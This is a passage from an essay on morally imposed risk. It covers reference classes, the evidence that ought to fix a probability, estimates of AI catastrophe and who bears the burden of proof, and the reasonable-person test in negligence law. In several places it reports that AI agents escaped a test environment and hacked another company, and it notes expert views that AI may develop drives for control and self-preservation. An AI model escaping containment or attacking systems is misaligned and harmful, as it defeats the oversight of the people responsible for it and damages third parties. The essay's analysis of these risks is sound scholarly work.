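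Both figures are correct frequencies, but neither is the single true risk of walking Faustus. This is the reference-class problem. Placani and Broadhead (2021), in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, trace it to John Venn, who noticed that every event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In their example, a man named John holds a knife to the throat of Mary, a 34-year-old hemophiliac with jujitsu training. The danger is very great for hemophiliacs, lower for 34-year-old women and lower still for jujitsu masters. It would be absurd to blame John by three different amounts for the same act.

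The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and A. J. Ayer proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This doesn't help Faustus's owner, because neither of the two classes contains the other and nobody may have recorded enough walks by experienced owners with leashed pit bulls. The narrowest class of all is this dog on this walk, which has no statistics. Placani and Broadhead also cite John Maynard Keynes's warning that following the narrowest-class rule can mean ignoring things we know but have no statistics for. If we learned that a woman liked to ride on the outside of moving cars, we would raise our estimate of her chance of dying young, even if nobody had compiled death rates for the hobby.

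Intentional risks have the same problem. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a case in which Beth wants to kill Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and hasn't noticed her. She loads what she reasonably takes to be one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, aims at him and pulls the trigger. The bullet is a blank. Revolvers loaded with a single blank never shoot anyone, but revolvers that a careful person believes to hold one live bullet fire it about one time in six. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defines risking harm as a non-trivial increase in its likelihood. Likelihood here is based on frequencies, and a community's values help determine what is trivial. But a community could agree about what is trivial and still not know whether to use zero or one in six as the likelihood that Beth would shoot Adam.

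Knowing more facts tends to push probability estimates toward 0 or 1 rather than toward a shared moderate value. In Rowe's second case, for example, Beth builds a lottery machine that spins 20 balls and shoots Adam if it draws number 13. The obvious probability is 1 in 20, but suppose a perfect predictor who knows every cause can see that 13 won't come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the objective risk doesn't harm Adam. Rowe thinks a subjective risk can't harm Adam either, because it exists only in Beth's mind.

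Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies by redefining the objective probability as the credence of an ideal reasoner who knows as many of the relevant facts as anyone could. If perfect prediction is possible, the probability of Adam's death is zero and he never faced a risk. If it isn't, Adam may face a real risk that is worth paying to remove. Stefánsson compares risk in this sense to temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner knows how hot it is.

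This seems a good answer to Rowe's question about harm, but it makes the objective probability even less useful as a standard of conduct, because Beth can't consult the ideal reasoner. Rowe points out that people usually have no access to the objective risk they impose, and that Beth wrongs Adam with the revolver even though it holds a blank. Beth shouldn't start the lottery machine either, because given everything she knows, Adam has a 1 in 20 chance of dying. Starting it would be wrong even if a predictor could have told her that the true figure was zero.

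### Choosing a description that others could accept

Stephen Perry, who argued that a risk is not itself a harm, claims that for moral purposes we can't say what risk one person imposed on another without assuming something about what the imposer ought to have known. He adds that scientific knowledge alone doesn't settle which assumptions to make, so we have to choose them on moral grounds.

The evasive landlord shows why this is plausible. A chemist can say how carbon monoxide spreads and an inspector can say how often boilers crack, but neither can say whether to judge the landlord by the 1 in 50,000 he had evidence for or by the 1 in 50 that a free inspection would almost certainly have revealed. That depends on what he owed the family. Perry's claim still allows that, once we have decided which evidence counts, people can be right or wrong about what probability it supports.

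A standard based on the imposer's credences is too lenient, and one based on mind-independent frequencies gives no definite guidance because of the reference-class problem. Oberdiek's solution, "epistemic contractualism", applies the contractualist idea of justification to descriptions of risk. As Simons explains it, an imposer has a moral duty to describe a risk in a way that can be justified to other people, including those exposed to it.

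The family had told the careless landlord about the headaches, so he can't justify his near-zero figure to them by saying he felt sure. Nor can the family reasonably demand that the careful landlord act on a crack that a competent inspection missed. The duty therefore can't depend on what a landlord happens to believe or on facts he had no access to. For a standard between these two, Oberdiek borrows accident law's reasonable person, who investigates the relevant causes with reasonable care but has ordinary human limits.

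Oberdiek adds that people who impose risks must give them their "gravest characterization". A mine owner in West Virginia, for example, must consider the danger to coal miners rather than the average danger to everyone who lives in coal country. Without this rule, an imposer could nearly always make a risk look small by choosing a wider class. In the Faustus case, the rule favors the figure of 20 accidents per million hours over 0.1.

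Simons doubts that Oberdiek's rule is clear enough. Miners who are inattentive, already ill or unwilling to wear safety equipment face a graver risk than miners in general. Should the owner use the figures for these groups? At the extreme, the description that gives the highest risk is "the person it will kill", whose chance of death is 100%. Steuwer's distinction between victims whose traits single them out beforehand and victims picked at random would rule out such a description. It allows "the miner with weak lungs" but not "the miner whom the roof will crush", if the collapse is truly random. Even with this limit, Oberdiek's rule needs some account of which vulnerabilities someone imposing a risk must look for. An employer can ask about weak lungs fairly easily, for example.

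Simons also questions whether the rule should always favor the person exposed. Most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, and when people impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits, insisting on the gravest description of each risk could forbid too much. The case for the rule is strongest when the person exposed imposes no similar risk in return, like a pedestrian who never drives or the family above the boiler.

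### If every probability is somebody's credence

Some Bayesians would reject the comparison. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences. In the most subjective version of the theory, mind-independent probabilities don't exist, and a person's credences need only be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. An "evidence-relative" probability would then be just the credence of whoever claims to know what the evidence supports.

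Two landlords can both be coherent and still reach very different estimates of the same risk. Suppose that soot and headaches are about 1,000 times as common with a cracked boiler as with a sound one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of a crack by 1,000 when the signs appear. A landlord who starts from the real frequency, odds of 1 to 999, ends at roughly even odds and so at a 1 in 100 chance of a death. Another, who starts from odds of one to a billion, ends at one to a million and puts the chance of a death at about 1 in 50 million, even though both have updated perfectly. Burri quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who calls this kind of Bayesianism "spectacularly permissive".

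Every probability estimate is made by someone, as the objection says, but that doesn't make all estimates equally good. The second landlord's mistake was to choose a starting probability that ignored the records of how often such boilers crack. Steuwer cites a widely accepted principle that people who know an objective probability should match their credence to it. A Bayesian who denies that objective probabilities exist can still count cracked boilers, and would need some reason to start with a probability a million times lower than the recorded rate.

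Burri therefore keeps the Bayesian idea but holds that the probability that matters for conduct is the coherent credence a conscientious and statistically competent reasoner would have on the available evidence. This reasoner spends significant time looking for data, discards poor studies and considers how well the rest fit the case. Such reasoners may still disagree when there are few records, as with an unprecedented AI catastrophe, and the evidence may support a range of probabilities rather than a single number.

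### How much to find out, and from whom

Imitating that reasoner is hard even for an honest dog owner. In one of the three approaches Burri considers, the owner keeps searching for studies of pit bulls, leashes and crowded streets, but would have to do the same for every other risky activity and learn statistics as well. In another, the owner uses the rough national figure, which in Burri's example is 0.00000137 accidents per hour, or about one per 730,000 hours, but this leaves out everything specific to Faustus.

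The owner could also adjust the national figure by guesswork. In Burri's version, the owner multiplies it by ten for the breed and by two for the crowded city, then divides by five for experience, by two for good temper and by two for the leash. The result is exactly the national figure, which looks reassuring, but the factor of ten was a guess. If the breed really raised the risk a thousandfold, the answer would be about 1 in 7,300. Wishful thinking can also easily distort such guesses, and Burri remarks that many dog owners are convinced their own dog would never attack anyone.

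How much a person must investigate a risk before imposing it should depend on what the investigation would cost and what harm it could prevent. The evasive landlord has no excuse, because the inspection was free. If inspections cost $100 each, checking 50,000 boilers like his would cost $5 million and prevent about one death per winter. People could reasonably disagree about whether to require that, because they could disagree about the value of a life and who should pay. How much evidence a person must gather therefore depends partly on how we weigh harms and benefits, which is another reason to think Perry is right.

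How much inquiry we should expect from people also depends on what they can do. Burri thinks it is too demanding to expect ordinary people to carry out new studies when the existing ones don't settle the question. That is sensible for dog owners, but it is a weak excuse for a manufacturer that has laboratories and plans to sell its product to millions. Nor can the manufacturer rely only on public knowledge if its own unpublished tests show a danger. The people exposed to a risk sometimes have better evidence than whoever imposes it. The family upstairs knew about the headaches first, so a reasonable inquiry has to include asking the people exposed what they have noticed.

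Sometimes even a thorough inquiry doesn't yield a probability for the particular case. Burri thinks this is usual, because a conscientious reasoner can nearly always name more relevant factors than anyone has measured. Burri concludes that moral principles shouldn't depend on each person's exact risk. Such principles can still be based on population figures, provided nobody mistakes these for a measurement of the individual case.

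Showing that a risk is within a limit often requires only an upper bound on it. Burri's Lisa is an experienced handler who walks a friendly, leashed Labrador in the countryside. Everything known about her walks makes them safer than average, so if the average risk is acceptable, hers is too. Faustus's owner can't argue this way, because the breed and the crowded streets raise the risk while the leash and experience lower it. But the owner can make the walk safer by muzzling Faustus, and no one needs to know the exact odds to do that.

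## How to judge the probability of an AI catastrophe without precedent

The landlords and the dog owner could at least start from a count of past accidents, but the physicists planning the first atomic bomb in 1942 had no earlier explosions to count. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere, which would leave nobody alive to record it.

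Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the answer in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They compared the energy that very hot nitrogen would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, rather than estimating a probability. The burning can spread only if the gains are larger. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed likely, the losses were larger at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could reach. They still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

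This is an upper bound, which is often all that an evidence-relative standard requires. But the bound can be wrong if the theory behind it is wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had underestimated it largely because they treated one form of lithium as nearly inert. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

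### Three ways to reach a number

Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none works for this risk.

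One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is induction from past cases. Car insurers do this well, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess that insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

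Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance.

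Researchers have since built such models anyway. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assigns loss of control over AI a monthly hazard, which is the chance that it happens that month given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazards add up to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. The paper cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this probability is 75% for a period of full-speed AI progress, so *H* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. If safety research halved *H*, the probability would fall to 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 50% is derived from the 75% estimate and is no better founded.

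Such models can still be useful for comparing policies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a 24-month pause that all sides respect leaves a 6.7% chance of global catastrophe if a full-speed takeoff (a period of very rapid gains in capability) lasts 18 months. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the refitted model gives 26.1%, so changing one assumption roughly quadruples the estimated risk. The corresponding estimates for racing ahead are 80% and 87%, which makes the pause much safer in both cases. Someone who accepts the model's structure could trust that ranking without trusting any of the four percentages.

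The remaining way is to ask people for their own probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses that let forecasters avoid explaining themselves.

### What experts and forecasters have estimated

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting nearer events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

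*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because some gave very large figures. The survey randomly assigned researchers to one of three wordings of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that all three produced medians of 5% or 10%.

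So the result doesn't depend on one phrase, but it may depend on who replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The questions differ, so this doesn't contradict the 5% median. Still, people who firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction would presumably mention it more often, so some of the 5% answers may be numbers people produce only when asked.

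The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked about two scenarios for 2030: a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

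| When | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 2.1% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
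| 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| 2026 | AI experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures are now old, and even the 2026 survey closed before July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Since then, Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, has put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Individual estimates differ much more than the medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists.

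Some estimates are high because they use a broad definition of catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic. The groups in the 2026 panel mostly agree on the probability of a smaller harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

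Informed people differ widely about the extreme cases. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop drives for control and self-preservation. The less worried experts also tended to know less about safety research. Among those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

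Some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, as Field suggests, but the evidence for this is thin. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. The correlation between knowing one central safety concept and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

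Hearing arguments can change people's estimates of AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction, argued at the event that the risk is serious. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event presented no new experiment, but an argument can be new evidence to someone who hasn't heard it before.

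### Whether a track record can help

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters each answer a long series of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

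The floor, ε, is 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have true probabilities below it, and on those the two answers barely differ. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, the average gap between the two answers is of order ε². Chance shifts an average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*), so the gap can be detected only when *N* is of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Under this score, the gap is of order ε³, so *N* must be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

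These figures are so large because the questions about rare events are mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose instead that the cautious forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events, each with a true chance of one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or just under 5%, so 300 uneventful outcomes would be good evidence that 1% was too high. Overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, but for AI there is no reference class of 300 comparable threats to humanity with known outcomes.

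Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Logarithmic scoring also gives unsure forecasters an incentive to err on the high side, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is infinite. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how large the error is.

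The size of the error matters when someone multiplies the estimate by eight billion lives. A 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous payoff justifies acting on any probability above zero. The comparison is fair to someone who reasons that way, but less fair to someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

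### Acting on guesses

People who refuse to give a number still make an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Both statements depend on probabilities, and readers will interpret "negligible" and "probably" differently. With numbers, people can at least see how much they disagree, but numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

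Forecasts can also be useful for events that happen only once. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since forecasters can learn from past wars. They accept forecasts of AI milestones for the same reason. Such forecasts could indirectly test the rival views of AI. Anyone whose view made an escape like the one in July 2026 almost unthinkable has some reason to revise that view, whatever probability they had given to extinction.

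Financial markets show that institutions can take subjective probabilities seriously without a formal method behind them. A single company doesn't go bankrupt often enough for anyone to calculate a frequency, but investors still guess how likely it is to go bankrupt. The share price combines their guesses, and banks, managers and pension funds act on the price.

But traders lose money when they guess badly, and nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will end. Investors also mostly risk their own money, so they needn't justify their guesses to anyone else. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic planned to warn potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor alarmed by that warning can decline to buy shares, but third parties can't opt out of the risk.

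Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes giving more than one number for such a risk. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, then judging by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence *for* a star supports a "Belief" of 1/6. The "Plausibility" of a star is 1 minus the evidence against it, or 4/6, because four sides could have one. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, here about the three sides you haven't seen.

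Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 25% alone doesn't show how much the expert assigned to ignorance. It could come from (0.25, 0.75, 0), if the expert thinks the relevant facts are known and the rest is chance, or from (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), if the expert knows almost nothing.

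The method has trouble combining opinions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 0.042 and another 0.03. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts asked for three numbers are still trying to quantify the unknowable. The method lets experts be honest about their ignorance, but it doesn't settle which number a decision-maker should act on.

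### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on the political premise that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people who benefit from those models to prevent a speculative harm. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

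This exception is hard to defend when the decision exposes everyone else. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its next model will cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and releases it. The developer has no reference class, tested theory or record of predicting extinctions either. Informed people reject the figure, and some put the chance 10,000 times higher. If a contested high estimate can't justify restricting the developer, it is unclear why a contested low one should justify exposing eight billion people. The release may be a private decision in law, as is a taxi driver's decision to jump a bridge with a boat underneath, but both put other people at risk.

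Defenders of the exception can point out that only the state fines and imprisons people, so it owes them a stricter justification. This is a good reason to hold governments to a high standard, but it doesn't exempt private parties who impose risks from meeting any standard at all. They have some obligation under every account of imposed risk, from McCarthy's to Scanlon's.

A better reply is that the reversal proves too much, since anyone can imagine a disaster and challenge an inventor to rule it out. If failing to disprove a danger were enough to forbid an activity, nobody could do anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether we would take their word for an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and we wouldn't. So before a developer owes an answer, the worry needs some support, such as a mechanism that people can examine and signs that parts of it are real. Teller's question met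 this condition, because physicists knew that nuclei can fuse and release energy. The worry about AI now has some support too, since AI agents have escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. This is more evidence than anyone has for an alien landing, though it falls far short of showing that AI could defeat humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. In a note, they decline to examine why forecasters might *under*estimate the risk, because the people demanding limits rely on high estimates. That follows if the default is freedom to build and release AI. If the default is instead that nobody may expose others to a serious new danger without good reason, the developer must justify the low estimate, and the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk matter most.

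Both defaults rest on assumptions. Treating development as the default assumes that it is an ordinary liberty until somebody demonstrates harm, and that the demonstration will come in time to act on it. Treating restraint as the default assumes that the evidence is already strong enough to require a response, and that waiting would do less harm than a mistake. But waiting could mean that people die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Restrictions might also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, though a reader replied beneath their essay that if forecasts are this unreliable, they can't be confident about that prediction either.

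Lohn's numbers show why better forecasting wouldn't end this dispute, since two regulators can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about who must produce more of it. An expert whose three parts are (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) has a Belief in catastrophe of 0.1% and finds it 99.7% plausible. A regulator who requires proof of danger will allow the release because of the 0.1%, while one who requires proof of safety will stop it because of the 99.7%.

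A developer is usually better placed than outsiders to produce evidence about the risk, because it has the model, the test results and the power to delay release. It also gains from the release. These are reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer once a worry has passed the first test, but not to demand a precise probability that nobody could supply. The atmospheric report suggests a more reasonable demand, which is that the developer state the ways a catastrophe could happen, make assumptions that lean toward danger, and show outsiders why each way would still fail. This may be easy for a weak model, because a system that can't carry out the necessary steps can't cause the catastrophe, whatever its goals. As models gain those abilities, the developer has to rely on claims about how they will behave, and it has nothing like the physics that Teller and his colleagues could use to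 support such claims.

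## The reasonable person test in accident law

Courts mostly deal with fires, falls and collisions, and rarely have to judge a danger as unfamiliar as advanced AI. They decided long ago whether someone who honestly believed a thing was safe has to pay damages when it harms a neighbor. English judges considered that question in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a case about a haystack.

Carelessly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself. In 1835 Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and rented out. People disagreed about whether the rick would burn, but for five weeks Menlove was repeatedly warned that it might. When someone advised him to take it down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay as a precaution, which may have made things worse. The rick caught fire, and the fire spread through his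 barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They added that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a standard to apply.

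Chief Justice Tindal thought a rule based on each person's judgment would be less certain than one based on what a prudent man would have done. Individual judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", he said, whereas juries had always been able to decide what a prudent man would have done. The court let the verdict stand.

Menlove might have lost even under the test he asked for. He said he would chance it, so he presumably knew there was a risk. His stock was insured, and one of the judges thought he had the insurance in mind when he said it. If so, he may have estimated the probability reasonably but been at fault in how he weighed the harm and how much danger to someone else's cottages he was willing to accept.

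Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave fuller reasons for an external standard in *The Common Law* (1881). One was that courts can't measure a person's powers and limitations precisely enough to apply a personal standard accurately. Holmes thought a better reason was that people who live together have to give up some of their peculiarities for the general welfare. If a man is born hasty and awkward, the "courts of Heaven" will no doubt allow for it, but his accidents trouble his neighbors just as much as if he had been guilty of neglect. Holmes also thought that people must be able to know the law they have to obey. Courts that see the same situation often enough can replace "be prudent" with a definite rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, but they couldn't do this if each case depended on what the defendant sincerely thought.

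### How a court applies the test

A court that uses the reasonable person standard has to establish what the defendant knew or should have known. This is close to the probability that the evidence supports after a reasonable inquiry, which separated the three landlords with cracked boilers. Tindal cited an old rule that someone who burns weeds near a boundary must pay if the fire spreads, unless a sudden, unforeseeable wind carried it. He also had no doubt that a chemist would be liable for a fire caused by leaving together ingredients that are harmless alone but can ignite when combined.

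The court then considers what a careful person with that knowledge would have done. It weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Menlove, for example, could have prevented the loss of two houses by taking down a haystack. The American judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula in 1947.

Following common practice in a trade is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device.

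The court must also decide which of the defendant's traits the imaginary reasonable person shares. In *Carol Creasy v. Lloyd Rusk* (2000), the Indiana Supreme Court restated the usual American rule, which compares a child with a reasonable person of similar age, intelligence and experience. In some states, very young children can't be negligent at all. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, describes a 2016 Utah case in which a four-year-old threw a rubber toy and blinded his babysitter in one eye. Utah's Supreme Court adopted the institute's rule that a child under five cannot be liable for negligence. Courts usually make no allowance for age when a child does something dangerous that is normally for adults, such as driving a car.

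The test also allows for physical disability. As Holmes put it, nobody requires a blind man to see, but he must consider his blindness when deciding what to do. Special skill raises the standard, so a surgeon must operate as well as a competent surgeon would.

Courts make no allowance for an adult's inexperience or poor judgment. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. England's Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, which nobody could have met after a few lessons.

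Mental illness usually makes no difference either. *Liability in negligence of the mentally ill* (Orchard, 2016) discusses *Dunnage v Randall*, in which a man with undiagnosed paranoid schizophrenia set himself on fire and burned his nephew. The trial judge found that the uncle had not acted voluntarily and so owed no duty of care. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that he had failed to take reasonable care. According to the New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2015), a mentally ill defendant escapes liability only if the illness entirely removed his responsibility.

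### Is it fair to people who can't do better?

Menlove and the uncle may both have been as careful as they were able to be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in the 1960s that before we punish someone for negligence, we should ask whether the person failed to take precautions that anyone with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this person, with these capacities, could have taken them. It seems unjust to blame someone who could not have taken them.

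The objection is strongest when the law punishes people, and British judges have partly accepted it in such cases. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to go out by itself. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned their convictions for reckless damage because a person must be aware of a risk to be reckless about it.

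An accident lawsuit is different because the loss has already happened and someone has to bear it. If Menlove doesn't pay for the cottages, Vaughan does, and Vaughan couldn't have done better either. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein develops this reply in *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999). People want both freedom to act and security from what others do, and fair rules must protect both interests equally for everyone. Under a best-judgment test, how much security Vaughan was entitled to would depend on the intelligence of whoever owned the next field. Equal protection also means that an unusually timid neighbor couldn't forbid Menlove to build a haystack anywhere within a mile.

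This is a convincing argument against Menlove's test, but concern for security doesn't by itself justify the reasonable person standard. A careful farmer's rick can also burn down a cottage, so the same concern could support making farmers pay for every fire. Ripstein needs the interest in freedom to explain why careful farmers don't have to. People who had to pay for all the harm they caused, however careful they were, would find many ordinary activities too risky.

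The exceptions also need an explanation, since a toy thrown by a four-year-old can blind someone as easily as one thrown by an adult. A plausible defense of the allowance for children is that everyone benefits from it as a child, and other people can usually see when they are near a child. Schizophrenia affects few people, and others often can't see it. These differences are a reason to protect the people nearby, but they don't make someone with schizophrenia any more able to take care.

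How unfair this is depends partly on who pays. The nephew in *Dunnage* claimed under his uncle's household insurance, so an insurer paid. Without insurance, the same rule could financially ruin someone for having an illness. New Zealand largely avoids the problem because in 1974 it abolished lawsuits for personal injury and set up a general scheme that compensates injured people regardless of who was at fault.

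### Risks that people accept for themselves

Courts are much more willing to accept a person's own judgment of a risk when that person is the one who got hurt. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly and freely accepts a danger usually can't sue over the resulting injury. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase* (1929), a young man broke his kneecap on a Coney Island ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that made people fall over. He had watched others fall before he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected his claim, remarking that "the timorous may stay at home". The amusement park didn't have to prove that a reasonable person would have ridden the Flopper.

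American courts have traditionally asked what the particular victim knew and understood, rather than what a careful person would have noticed. The victim must also have accepted the risk freely. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man drilling rock in a railway cutting knew the danger from a crane that repeatedly swung stones over his head, but he kept working until one fell on him. The House of Lords held that staying in his job did not mean he had agreed to bear the risk. The driving instructor in *Nettleship* had not agreed to bear his risk either, since he had checked before the lessons that the car's insurance covered him.

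*Creasy* is harder to reconcile with that principle. Rusk, who had Alzheimer's disease, kicked Creasy, a nursing assistant who was helping to put him to bed. The Indiana court decided that mentally disabled adults should generally meet the ordinary standard of care, but it rejected her claim because looking after patients she knew to be combative was her job. The court held that Rusk owed her no duty, not that she had assumed the risk, but someone could have made the same argument against the man under the crane, that facing a known danger was his job.

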